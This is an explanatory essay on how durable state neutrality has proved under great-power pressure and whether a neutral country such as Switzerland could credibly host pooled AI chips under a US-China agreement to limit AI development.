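# How durable state neutrality has been under great-power pressure, and whether a neutral country could host pooled AI chips

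## What neutrality means and what a host of pooled AI chips would do

Neutrality is the legal position of a state that stays out of a war between other states. Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland have kept out of military alliances for long periods while stronger states pressed them to take sides. Finland joined NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and most of Europe, in 2023, and Sweden joined in 2024. Switzerland and Austria still belong to no military alliance.

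The history of neutral states bears on how the United States and China could enforce an agreement to limit the AI systems they build. Such systems need thousands of specialised chips, so the agreement would need a way to track them. Neither government would feel safe about chips on the other's soil, because the other could expel the inspectors and start using the chips again. A neutral country could hold the chips instead, but the arrangement would be only as reliable as that country's ability to refuse a great power.

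### Neutrality law and neutrality policy

Neutrality law is the part of international law that sets out what a state outside a war must and must not do. Most of it goes back to a peace conference at The Hague, and the main text for land war is the *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907). Article 1 makes neutral territory inviolable. Article 2 forbids belligerents, the states at war, to move troops or convoys of munitions or supplies across it. Article 5 forbids the neutral to allow such crossings, so a government that knowingly lets a belligerent's troop trains through breaks the law itself. Under Article 10, a neutral's use of force to resist a violation does not count as a hostile act.

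The rules on trade are looser. Under Article 7 a neutral need not stop the export of arms, or of "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet". If it does restrict such exports, Article 9 obliges it to restrict them impartially for both sides. Supply by the neutral state itself is another matter. In *Neutralität und Ausfuhr von Kriegsmaterial* (2026), the Swiss foreign ministry, known as the FDFA, explains that a neutral may not give belligerents war material from its own army's stocks, while private firms may sell to them subject to equal treatment. AI chips are plainly of use to an army. On a straightforward reading, a host state that stopped one belligerent from collecting its chips would have to stop the other as well, and a host that owned the chips would have less freedom to hand them over than a private company would. (The Convention has separate rules for telegraph and wireless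 equipment.)

This law has gaps. Under Article 20, the Convention applies only if every belligerent is a party to it, though the FDFA regards the Hague rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. According to the ministry's overview page, *Neutrality* (2026), neutrality law covers wars between states but not civil wars or military operations that the UN Security Council has authorised.

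Neutrality policy is everything a neutral state does beyond its legal duties to make other states believe in its neutrality. No treaty sets this policy, and governments adjust it as circumstances change. Economic sanctions are the usual example. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, holds that the country can join sanctions and remain neutral, and it adopted most of the European Union's sanctions against Russia on that basis. Whether Russia agrees still matters, because the policy is meant to make Swiss neutrality credible to other states.

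Any state can stay neutral in a particular war, but a permanently neutral state commits to staying neutral in all future wars, which restricts what it may do in peacetime. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) calls this the anticipatory effect of neutrality. According to the ministry's *Neutrality and security policy* (2026), Switzerland may hold military exercises and share information with foreign partners, provided it takes on no obligation or dependency that would make neutrality impossible if a partner went to war. A contract to host chips for the United States and China would have to meet this condition before construction began. A clause requiring Switzerland to keep computing for one of them during a war between the two would probably violate it.

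Military non-alignment is a weaker commitment than neutrality. A militarily non-aligned state stays out of alliances but does not promise to be neutral in every war. Sweden and Finland described themselves this way before they joined NATO. Because neither had a neutrality treaty, they could join without breaking one.

### How the four states became neutral

Switzerland's neutrality is the oldest in law. The great powers of Europe recognised it as permanent in 1815, after the defeat of Napoleon, and guaranteed Swiss territory. The Swiss have never made neutrality a goal. The Diet of 1847 refused to list it among the purposes of the new federal constitution because it was a means to an end, according to the FDFA's *Neutrality as an instrument* (2026). The constitution tells government and parliament to safeguard neutrality but does not define it, and Swiss voters declined to add a stricter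 definition in September 2026. When Switzerland joined the United Nations in 2002, it declared that it remained neutral as a member, according to Le News' *Swiss neutrality 5 things you ought to know* (2022). Because Swiss neutrality is so loosely defined, the government could fairly easily fit an unusual role like chip hosting into it, but could also reinterpret it under pressure.

Sweden has no founding document of this kind. It last went to war in 1814, in a short campaign against Norway. Historians usually date its neutrality to 1834, when King Karl XIV Johan wrote to the British and Russian governments that the union of Sweden and Norway meant to keep out of their conflicts. Neutrality then became a customary policy, though Sweden followed it less consistently than its reputation suggests. Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse's *Sweden's alliances through 200 years. Neutrality's repeated farewell*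 describes a manuscript whose author finds the familiar phrase about 200 years of neutrality simplified and somewhat misleading, because Sweden was at times deliberately not neutral, above all in the nineteenth century.

Finland became independent in 1917 and declared itself neutral between the wars. In the *Declaration between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden* (1938), the five Nordic governments agreed to apply similar neutrality rules if foreign powers went to war. Eighteen months later the Soviet Union attacked Finland. According to *Neutrality*, in the Country Studies handbooks, Finnish policy had not been neutral enough to satisfy Soviet security concerns. After its defeat, Finland tried neutrality again, on Soviet terms. A 1947 treaty confirmed a Soviet military base on Finnish soil, and a 1948 treaty of friendship and mutual assistance committed Finland to resist an attack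 by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory. The preamble of the 1948 treaty also recorded Finland's wish to stay out of great-power conflicts, and Finnish governments built a policy of neutrality on that wish. According to E-International Relations, they presented the policy as a virtue but pursued it out of necessity until the treaty lapsed in 1992.

Austria was the last to become neutral. Germany annexed it in 1938, so there was no Austrian state to be neutral in the Second World War, and the four victorious Allies occupied the country from 1945. Austria accepted neutrality to get them to leave. In April 1955 an Austrian delegation signed a memorandum in Moscow that committed the country to permanent neutrality on the Swiss model, according to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*. The State Treaty that restored independence followed on 15 May, and on 26 October parliament passed the *Constitutional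 Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955). In it, Austria declares neutrality "of her own free will", which is legally correct but understates the pressure it was under. The law also permanently rules out military alliances and foreign military bases. The ban on bases could matter for chips, because a plan to put American or Chinese guards around a site near Vienna would conflict with it.

Austrians have grown attached to their neutrality, even though it originated in Soviet pressure. In yearly surveys by University of Innsbruck researchers, about 80 percent say neutrality is part of the country's identity, and very few would give it up (Huber 2026, *Österreichs Ja-aber-Neutralität*).

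| | 1939 | 1955 | 1995 | 2022 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral |
| Austria | Part of Germany since 1938 | Under occupation, then permanently neutral from 26 October | Permanently neutral; joins the EU | Permanently neutral | Permanently neutral |
| Sweden | Neutral by its own declaration | Militarily non-aligned | Militarily non-aligned; joins the EU | Militarily non-aligned; applies to NATO in May | In NATO since March 2024 |
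| Finland | Neutral by its own declaration until the Soviet attack in November | Neutral by policy, with a defence treaty with the Soviet Union | Militarily non-aligned; joins the EU | Militarily non-aligned; applies to NATO in May | In NATO since April 2023 |

Only Switzerland has the same entry in every column. It is also the only one of the four that was permanently neutral when the Second World War began, so the evidence on how permanent neutrality holds up in a general European war comes from a single country.

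### Why anyone would pool chips, and where

The most detailed plan for pooling AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that wants governments to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. It has published a draft treaty, with commentary, on the website If Anyone Builds It. In a companion paper from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) imagine a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members do not trust each other, so each must be able to check the others to its own satisfaction.

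Chips are the easiest thing to check, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive machines from a handful of manufacturers, while an algorithm fits on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce this, they would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside monitored facilities. The limit of 16 follows from the thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed carry out about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so someone cheating with a cluster just under the limit would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

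Once the chips are in known places, inspectors can confirm what they are being used for or that they are switched off. The commentary on the draft treaty also favors gathering them because other parties could then destroy them more easily if a government kept breaking the rules. MIRI's staff propose pooling because today's chips lack secure built-in controls that would let an outsider monitor them remotely. They think developing such controls could take two to five years, and retrofitting chips that are already tracked perhaps one to two years. If that work succeeds, much of the need for a host will disappear, so a neutral country might build facilities that are needed for a decade or less.

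The MIRI draft is conservative about where chips are kept. Large data centres would stay where they are, under the same private owners, but with inspectors. Small clusters would move to larger monitored sites, and their owners would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country's main stock of chips would therefore remain on its own soil, which is practical but doesn't resolve the original worry that a country could expel the inspectors.

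*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also mentions using a neutral country, though for a narrower purpose. It describes a "mutually trusted data center", a facility that every party believes is secure enough to handle its secrets, and mentions building a new one in a neutral country as an option.

Other plans for international AI projects would mostly put the computers in member countries. The most specific is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It proposes a joint project to build AI that can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding states, which would be Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably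 also the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because of their place in the chip supply chain. None of these countries is neutral. The United States would get half because that would make it more likely to join and because electricity is generally cheaper there.

Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory outside Geneva, do not all involve a Swiss site. Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, floated the idea at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the GCSP, a security-policy centre in the city, and Switzerland has since launched its own international computing network on the same analogy. The European Union's plan, as Swissinfo describes it, is for a network of hubs across member states, with no headquarters and, at the time of the report, no fixed locations. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, would give ultimate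 control to the member countries, at first those of the EU and its close neighbours along with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Switzerland would then be one owner among many rather than a neutral custodian between rivals.

None of these plans goes as far as moving a great power's main stock of chips to a neutral state. The closest proposal is a checking centre.

### Three jobs for a host

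How hard a neutral country would have to resist depends on what job it had agreed to do, because the reasons to seize the pooled chips differ a good deal from one job to another. Seizure here means taking control of the chips in violation of the agreement, whether by the host state or an outside power.

The simplest job is storage, in which chips sit powered off in a guarded hall and inspectors count them. A hall of 100,000 H100s would hold about $3 billion worth of hardware at the mid-2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. The chips would be awkward to steal, because the thief would have to carry them out of the country and then find buildings, electricity and networking for them. That would take months, and the other parties would know from the first day. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones come out. The host itself would gain little from seizing them unless it had a large, empty data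 centre. Storage is more exposed to a demand that looks lawful, in which an owner announces that it is leaving the agreement and wants its property back. It is also exposed to sabotage, since a government that expects its rival to seize the chips may prefer to destroy them.

A checking centre needs far fewer chips but handles far more secrets. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips have done. A verifier picks some of the entries, reruns the work at the trusted checking centre and compares the results. The aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in 30 days. If checks confirm 7 million of them, 200,000 are left over. A run of 10^24 operations needs about 280,000 at the speeds given above, so the data centre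 narrowly passes. A second month with the same remainder would bring the total to 400,000, enough for such a run, so the verifiers have to keep a running count.

The centre must hold the code and data of the companies and governments it checks, at least for a time, to rerun their work. A foreign intelligence service, or the host's own, would gain far more by copying this material than soldiers would by storming the centre. It could do so without moving any chips or leaving any sign that the neutral state had given way. A great power that expected an unfavourable verdict could also press the host to delay the check or shut out an inspector, and a host that complied might describe this as an administrative problem. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure a tall order even as a technical matter.

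In the third job, the host runs a working data centre that several states share. The centre already has power and staff, and trained AI models may be loaded. Anyone who seized it could use the machines within hours without shipping anything, which tempts the host state as well as outsiders to take it. The temptation grows as the models become more capable, and would be strongest in a crisis, when a few weeks of extra computing might seem decisive. Short of seizing the centre, a host under pressure from one customer could slow another's work or cut it off without anyone crossing a border.

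Forethought's plan, which treats the United States as the likely culprit, has two precautions against this kind of takeover. Leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that disable the data centres. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, would be encrypted and split among the founders, and nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Both precautions would work as well in a neutral country as in the United States, and they would lower the reward for seizing the site if someone used the switches in time. But the switches would also let any one founder stop everyone else's work, so a great power could get its way by threatening to use them, without putting pressure on the host.

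## The case that a neutral state could keep the chips safe

Defenders of neutrality usually appeal to great powers' self-interest, not their goodwill. They argue that a great power would lose more than it gained by attacking or coercing a well-prepared neutral state, and that great powers can see this. Applied to chips, the argument has six premises.

1. An armed neutral can make an invasion cost more than it yields.
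2. Once other states have recognised a country's neutrality, they have a stake in it, and a breach is easy to see.
3. A neutral is useful to every side as a banker, messenger and meeting place, so each side prefers it intact.
4. The United States and China will not accept pooled chips on each other's soil, so the chips must go to a third country.
5. A small host could not use the chips to dominate their owners.
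6. A host that cheated would lose the reputation it lives on.

If all six claims are true, outside powers have good reason to leave the site alone, and the host has good reason to guard it honestly. The claims about invasion, recognition and usefulness are much older than AI, and the Swiss government has made versions of all three.

### Making an invasion unprofitable

Swiss planners called their Cold War strategy dissuasion. *Building a Stay-Behind Resistance Organization* (Stringer, 2017) explains that the army would fight first, its remnants would carry on as guerrillas in occupied areas, and the Swiss would wreck their own factories, railways and communications. An invader would gain hostile territory with little of value in it. At its peak the army had 625,000 soldiers, in a country of about 5.5 million people. From 1979 the government also ran a secret organisation, P-26, to lead the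 resistance after an occupation. It kept P-26 outside the army and the civil service so that a government that capitulated could not surrender it.

An attack is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to capture something worth more than what it would lose in taking it. A neutral state can guard the chips with soldiers, which increases the attacker's expected losses, and fit the site with demolition charges, which reduces the value of what the attacker can expect to capture.

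The American lawyer Stephen Halbrook, in *Target Switzerland* (1998), argues that an earlier version of this strategy kept Germany out during the Second World War. By Halbrook's count, 850,000 of 4.2 million Swiss were under arms. General Henri Guisan, the army's commander, planned to give up the lowlands and hold the Alps, where German tanks and aircraft would have been little use. In 1940 Guisan and the government also told the population to treat any announcement of surrender as enemy propaganda. Halbrook gives this order a lot of weight because it made it harder for Germany to take the country the easiest way, by frightening its leaders into giving up.

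Germany drew up invasion plans and never used them, but that is weak evidence for Halbrook's explanation. Halbrook himself says that Germany postponed its plans for 1941 to free its forces for the attack on the Soviet Union. A *Publishers Weekly* reviewer, whose review Halbrook reprints, criticises the book for relying mainly on journalism and doubts that militiamen with bolt-action rifles and 50 rounds each could have fought a mechanised army. Stringer acknowledges that the Cold War version of the strategy was never tested.

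The Swiss government's own claims are more modest. The Swiss Federal Council's *White Paper on Neutrality* (1993), which still guides Swiss practice, says that the country could have fought off a conventional attack alone during the Cold War, but that it had no defence against weapons of mass destruction and would need partners to stop long-range missiles. According to the Swiss Armed Forces, a 2004 reform made supporting the civilian authorities their main job and reduced national defence to a skill to be preserved.

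Threatening to destroy what an invader wants may suit chips better than it suited Switzerland. Blowing up their own railways would have hurt the Swiss for decades, so an invader could have doubted that they would do it. A country hosting pooled chips would lose much less by destroying them, particularly if they belonged to other countries, and a few guards could do it before a foreign army reached the building. The owners would have to agree to this in advance. The threat would also deter only an attacker that wanted to use the chips. One that wanted them destroyed could fire a missile from abroad.

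### Why other states want a neutral to survive

When the great powers recognised Swiss neutrality in 1815, they declared it to be "in the true political interest of all of Europe". The Swiss Federal Council attributes this interest to geography. Switzerland guards the Alpine passes on a main route between northern and southern Europe. The powers around it fought each other for dominance for centuries, and each could accept not holding the passes as long as no rival held them.

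Other governments have recognised Swiss neutrality again since then. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland’s policy of neutrality* lists recognition in the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, by the warring parties at the start of the Second World War, and in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which recognised every participating state's right to be neutral. The strategic reasons for supporting neutrality changed over time. During the Cold War, Switzerland and Austria formed a neutral wedge about 800 kilometres long between NATO's northern and southern members, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to want both countries neutral.

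The chip proposal probably matches Swiss history best in the great powers' motives. Each power could do without its share of the pooled chips as long as its rival did not get them either. Both would then have a reason to object if anyone interfered with the site, even if neither cared about the host country.

Recognition is also supposed to make breaches visible. The Swiss Federal Council stresses that a neutral must be predictable. If a country has behaved the same way for decades, other states notice when it stops, and an attacker can't easily claim self-defence. A chip site would be even easier to watch, because inspectors from the rival governments could be in the building every day. They would notice a missing rack of chips at once, though they would find it harder to prove that the host was stalling.

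One legal weakness is that other states' recognition of Swiss neutrality does not bind Switzerland to stay neutral. According to the white paper, the country chose permanent neutrality freely, never accepted an international obligation to keep it forever, and may give it up unilaterally. The owners of the chips would therefore need a separate treaty that bound the host for as long as the chips were there.

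The argument from usefulness starts from an admission in the same document that other countries will stop respecting neutrality unless it serves them too. Switzerland's main service is "good offices", the diplomatic term for hosting talks, carrying messages and mediating. It also acts as a protecting power, representing one country's interests in another when the two have broken off relations. Halbrook recounts that during the Second World War, Swiss officials represented the United States in Axis countries and inspected German camps that held American prisoners. Swiss banks were useful too, and historians still argue about how far economic ties, rather than the army, kept Germany out.

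The Swiss Federal Council did not think this usefulness was secure. It noted in 1993 that Switzerland had received fewer requests for good offices since 1945, that most now went to the United Nations, and that states with no tradition of neutrality, including superpowers, could also mediate. When the government reviewed its policy in 2022, it kept the 1993 approach and concluded that Swiss diplomats needed to show other countries what neutrality was good for, according to Swiss Federalism's *Federal Council adopts report on neutrality* (2022). AI gives them a new opportunity to do so, and in January 2026 the Federal Council confirmed in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that it wanted to bring an international AI summit to Geneva in 2027.

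Defenders of neutrality disagree about how strict it must be to remain useful. According to the Swiss Federal Council's summary, supporters of the initiative that Swiss voters rejected in September 2026 wanted the constitution to forbid sanctions on belligerents, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. They also wanted Switzerland to use its neutrality more for mediation. The government prefers to decide on sanctions case by case, and more than 70 percent of voters sided with it, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026). The stricter rule would have been safer for a chip owner. If China went to war over Taiwan, a Swiss government that was free to choose could join Western sanctions, which might cover Chinese chips held in Switzerland.

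### From a neutral country to a neutral chip site

Neither rival would plausibly agree to keep its chips on the other's soil, but a neutral host may still be unnecessary, since the MIRI draft relies on inspecting chips in their home countries. A neutral site becomes attractive only if the parties decide that such inspection is too easy to end. They are more likely to want one for a checking centre, which every side has to trust equally, than for either power's main stock of chips.

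A small host would have trouble exploiting chips it had seized, because the supply chain runs through other countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), the American company Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and a Taiwanese company manufactures more than 90 percent of the advanced ones. A host that cheated could expect no replacements. It would also need a spare data centre to run the seized chips, and the Forum puts the minimum for a large training site at 200 acres, or about 80 hectares. This reasoning works well for chips in storage but is much weaker for a working data centre with a very capable AI system already loaded, because nobody knows how much power such a system could give a small country.

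A country that earns a steady income from foreigners who trust it with their money, disputes and data would lose that income if it cheated as host of the chips. Cheating would benefit the country only if the one-time gain were larger than all the future income it would lose. Defenders of neutrality see smallness as an advantage because a small country with a large business of this kind has more to lose, relative to its size, than a great power does.

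The deposit protects only against cheating that someone would discover, so it would do little to stop secret copying at a checking centre. The calculation also doesn't cover a host that breaks its promise because a stronger state threatens it with something worse than a damaged reputation.

### Digital embassies and the Swiss offer

Several governments already offer to host other countries' computers in "digital embassies", though not those of rivals who want to restrain each other. A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, that stores a foreign country's data and runs its programs under that country's law. Estonia invented the arrangement after large cyberattacks in 2007. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 so that copies of essential government records would survive if its systems at home failed, and Monaco made a similar agreement in 2021, according to the World Economic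 Forum.

The host state may not enter an embassy or read its archives without permission, and a digital embassy extends this protection to servers. The two countries can write the protection into a treaty, as Estonia and Luxembourg did, or the host can pass a law that lets foreign customers stay under their own country's law in designated data centres, as Bahrain has done. A law is quicker but gives the guest weaker immunity than a treaty. Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that offers three versions of the arrangement, ranging from a site that operates only under the guest's law to a shared site where foreign law covers particular workloads.

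At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Alexandre Fasel, the state secretary at the Swiss foreign ministry, said that countries would compete to host digital embassies and that neutrality and stability would help Switzerland win, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). He also mentioned Swiss technical skills, access for guests to a supercomputer in Lugano, and Apertus, an AI model whose training data and design are public. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, was on the same panel and offered energy, water and fast permits. The Swiss Federal Council has made the role of "digital host state" a priority for 2026, with a focus on secure data centres and cloud services for the international organisations in Geneva.

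In March 2026 drones hit Amazon data centres in West Asia, and Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* credits the Gulf war with making the concept mainstream. Governments that want a backup abroad now have a reason to prefer a host far from any fighting, which favours Switzerland over its competitors in the Gulf.

A digital embassy would still be the wrong legal model for pooled chips. It serves a single guest state, and the host's main duty is to stay out of it. The World Economic Forum recommends encryption that no intermediary can unlock, a record of every request by the host for access, and a guaranteed right for guests to leave with their data and programs. Those terms make sense for Estonia, but a chip agreement would need nearly opposite ones, because inspectors must be able to see what the chips are doing and no owner may decide alone to remove them.

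Suppose the United States kept chips in a Swiss hall under American law. Chinese inspectors would have no more right to enter it than they have to enter a data centre in Virginia, and American staff could ship the chips home whenever Washington asked. To prevent this, each owner would have to give up the immunity that makes a digital embassy attractive, and Swiss police would have to be willing to stop an owner's trucks at the gate. The parties could write a treaty that required a joint decision to open the site, so that neither the host nor any single owner could open it alone. The Forum suggests that a joint commission could review access records, but this would give the parties far less control than a joint decision over access.

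Li and Mueller (2026), in *Shared infrastructure can enable sovereign AI*, raise two questions that even ordinary digital embassies have to settle: what happens if a government invokes emergency powers, and who can physically enter the building. If rivals owned the chips, most of the agreement would be about those two questions. Fasel offered to keep a guest's property safe for the guest. Promising to withhold the property from its owner would be harder, and a great power would be much more likely to test that promise.

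### What the case predicts

If the defenders of neutrality are right, armed and useful neutrals should avoid conquest when their neighbours go to war, and neutrals that are poorly armed or of little use should do worse. We should also see neutrals refuse demands from friends as well as enemies, as Switzerland did with the United States in 2026. This matters because China would gain nothing from a host that could refuse only China.

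A neutral country can keep its independence by giving a great power what it demands, so a host could survive while the owners lost their chips. The most informative cases are therefore those in which a neutral country depended on a great power and could have met its demand with little harm to itself.

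## The case that a neutral state would give way

Some sceptics hold that neutrality lasts only while geography and the balance of power allow it, however well the neutral state behaves. Others accept that neutral states often survive, but think they do so by giving the stronger side what it wants. Both arguments should worry an owner of pooled chips, because its rival could invade the host country and seize the chips, or the host could hand them over.

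### Neutrality by permission

The classic example is Melos, a small Aegean island that tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC the Athenians and their allies landed more than 3,000 soldiers and told the islanders to submit. Thucydides presents the negotiations as a dialogue in *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation). The Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, since "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians ask to be friends of both sides and allies of neither. The Athenians refuse, because their subjects would see an independent Melos as a sign of weakness.

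The Melians then try two arguments that defenders of neutrality still use. They warn that an attack will turn every other neutral state against Athens, and they expect Sparta to rescue them because Spartans founded their city. In Thucydides' account, the Athenians reply that mainland neutrals feel too secure in their freedom to take precautions against Athens, and that Spartans take risks only when they are clearly stronger. Sparta sent no army. The Athenians besieged the city, killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled 500 colonists on the island. Melos is an imperfect test of neutrality because the Melians had become openly hostile after earlier Athenian raids, but it shows that a great power may attack a neutral mainly to impress third parties, even when the neutral has little worth taking.

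*Realism, Small States and Neutrality* (Simpson, 2018) treats the dialogue as a founding text of realism, which explains international politics by power and the need to survive. Realists expect a threatened state either to join others against the strongest power or to side with it, so they have trouble explaining states that do neither and survive. Their best answer is that such states fit into a balance between larger ones. The Soviet Union could arguably have occupied Austria and Finland after the Second World War, as it did Poland, but their neutrality satisfied its concerns and gave the Western powers a buffer zone. If that explanation is right, either superpower could have ended the arrangement by deciding it no longer needed a buffer, and Austria and Finland could have done little to stop it.

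Small states have treated neutrality as a fallback. In the 1920s many of them relied on the League of Nations, whose members had promised joint sanctions against aggressors. After the sanctions against Italy collapsed in 1936, eight small states, including Switzerland, Sweden and Finland, announced in veiled terms that the promise no longer bound them, as *The Resurrection of Neutrality in Europe* (Morgenthau, 1939) recounts. Within four years Germany or the Soviet Union had attacked five of the eight. Some 22 European states chose neutrality when war approached in 1939, and only five stayed out to the end, according to *Victims or actors?*, Wylie's introduction to an edited volume on the European neutrals.

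The political scientist Efraim Karsh argues in *Neutrality and Small States* (1988) that location is perhaps the main constraint on a state's survival. New technology can change a location's strategic value. Wylie argues that air power turned neutral countries into strategic ground, citing an airfield in northern Denmark that Germany used to justify its invasion. Aircraft had made Danish territory more useful to Germany, even though Denmark was no less neutral than before. A country hosting pooled chips could likewise keep all its promises and still become a target because the chips had become more important.

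### Survival by payment

Golson (2011) concluded in *The economics of neutrality* that Spain, Sweden and Switzerland made up for weak armies during the Second World War by offering the belligerents economic concessions. In a later column for VoxEU, Golson extends the argument to Portugal. These countries sold the belligerents goods such as Swedish iron ore and Portuguese tungsten, provided shipping and insurance, and let them buy on credit. By the end of the war Britain owed Portugal the equivalent of 28.6 percent of Portugal's annual output. The neutrals did not deliver everything they offered. Spain promised Germany 100,000 workers but never had as many as 10,000 there, though Golson thinks even the promises helped dissuade Germany from invading.

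Such concessions need not break neutrality law, which allows private firms to trade with both sides. But the nearer or stronger belligerent can usually demand more. *Innocent Blood*, a student article by Bollt that draws on Karsh's book, explains that Sweden could satisfy Germany with ore and transit rights because no other power in the region mattered after April 1940. When two powers are evenly matched, a favour to one antagonises the other. Concessions therefore protect a neutral state most easily when one power dominates its region, which is also when the state has the least reason to treat the other side fairly.

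Demands can also spread beyond trade to speech. Morgenthau notes that before the war the German press promoted "intellectual neutrality", meaning that people in neutral countries should not criticise totalitarian governments even in private. The Swiss government protested, but Wylie writes that after Germany's victories in 1940 all the neutrals struggled to meet impossibly high standards of impartiality in speech and the press. The host of a checking centre might face a similar demand to keep quiet about an inspector's findings.

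Historians disagree about how harshly to judge the neutrals. Crowe writes that in both world wars neutrals often compromised their national integrity to stay out of the fighting. Wylie quotes the French writer Chateaubriand, who accused the Swiss of founding a bank on other people's disasters, but adds that many governments kept trading because they feared a return of the unrest of the 1930s. Wylie also insists that the neutrals were not helpless and chose how to conduct their neutrality. Golson defends them on the grounds that survival was everything for a small state. Blame matters less for chips, because an owner whose rival ended up using its chips would be no better off if the host had acted from fear rather than greed.

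Golson studied countries that survived, but some of the countries Germany invaded may have offered concessions just as large. It is therefore hard to tell how much the survivors' safety was due to their concessions and how much to Germany having less reason to attack them.

### Karsh's account as an inequality

In Karsh's account, a neutral state should persuade belligerents both that they gain from its neutrality (the positive component of its policy) and that they would lose far more than they gained by violating it (the negative component). Karsh argues that being useful is not enough, because a belligerent that would lose almost nothing by violating a state's neutrality may be tempted to do so even for a negligible benefit.

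One way to write this is as an inequality. A great power leaves the neutral alone as long as

*G* < *C* + *S*

*G* is the gain the power expects from seizing what the neutral holds. It includes the benefit of keeping the prize from a rival, and it is smaller if the neutral is likely to destroy the prize first. *C* is the cost of seizure in soldiers, equipment, time and damaged relations with other states. *S* is the value of the services, such as banking or diplomatic messages, that the neutral provides now and would stop providing after an attack.

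The Netherlands in the First World War illustrates both terms on the right. Bollt recounts that an army of 200,000 led German planners to drop the country from the Schlieffen Plan, their scheme for invading France through its neutral neighbours. That army raised *C*. Dutch ports also let Germany trade despite the British blockade. Britain would have closed that route if Germany had taken the ports, so an invasion would have had a high *S*. The Dutch still suffered for their neutrality, since the Allies were seizing Dutch ships by March 1918.

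A neutral state's services give it little protection if the great power can get them elsewhere. The economist Mancur Olson argued that belligerents can generally find substitutes for what they lack. Golson replies that British ball bearings made without Swedish steel failed so often that they grounded many aircraft, and that nobody could easily replace Swiss diplomats as go-betweens. A data centre would probably protect its host less than these did, because a great power that seized it would keep the computing and lose only the host's other services.

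The great power's leaders also have to estimate all three terms, and they may get them wrong. Bollt's main argument is that a neutral's fate depends partly on how well those leaders judge the consequences. An ideological government may hardly weigh them. Wylie writes that Hitler had no respect for neutrality, which makes the Second World War a harsher test than a dispute between more cautious rivals would be.

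### When computing power becomes decisive

Suppose a great power would gain 20 units of value by seizing a hall of pooled chips. It would lose 60 units from the invasion itself, along with services worth another 30. It leaves the host alone because the total loss of 90 exceeds the gain.

Now suppose that AI becomes so important to military and economic power that the same hall is worth 150. The host's army and diplomats haven't changed, so the right-hand side is still 90 and an attacker would gain by seizing the hall. To deter seizure again with its army alone, the host would have to make an invasion more than twice as damaging to the attacker, raising that term from 60 to over 120. Few small countries could do that in the time it takes to train a new generation of AI models. The gain from seizure rises, however, only if computing power becomes more important faster than the hardware ages.

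*The foreign policies of small states* defines a small state partly by its limited capacity to defend itself against "an equally motivated great power". Small states sometimes hold out because the great power cares less about the outcome than they do. In 1941, for example, Germany had more urgent uses for its army than conquering Switzerland. If American or Chinese leaders came to believe that computing power would settle their rivalry, a country hosting the chips could no longer count on caring more than they did.

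The great power might not need to invade. Threatening trade restrictions might cost it only 5 units and leave most of the host's services in place, so the threat would be worthwhile even for a modest concession, such as a delayed inspection. Coercion therefore becomes attractive at a much lower chip value than invasion does, particularly for a power that also controls the supply of new chips.

By the same arithmetic, the host could save itself by letting the great power use half of the computing in the hall. An invasion would then gain the great power only the other half, worth 75. That is less than 90, so the host would keep its independence, but the other owners would lose computing they had asked the host to protect.

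### The host's own temptation

A rise in the value of computing would tempt the host as well. The income it would lose by cheating would not grow with the value of the chips, so at some point a government might decide that using the chips was worth more than that income. It could tell itself this was self-defence, especially if it expected one of the great powers to take the chips anyway.

A host that stole the chips for itself would unite the United States and China against it, so open theft is unlikely. It would be safer for the host to side with one owner, letting that owner use the whole site in return for protection and a share of the computing. The host would then face only one hostile great power and have the other's support. It could also present the decision as a change in neutrality policy. For the excluded owner, this would be worse than an ordinary theft because its rival would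 have the chips. The host would be most tempted if the site was already working and its own staff could operate it.

### The other rival's reaction

Defenders of neutrality can reply that the numbers above leave out the most important deterrent. If the United States seized the chips, China would respond, and the more the chips mattered, the more strongly it would respond. The damage from that response belongs in *C*. Suppose the response would do 200 units of damage, the gain from seizing the chips is 150, and the rest of *C* is 90. The United States should then leave the site alone if it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that China will respond, because at 30 percent the expected damage is 60, which raises *C* to 150 and cancels the gain.

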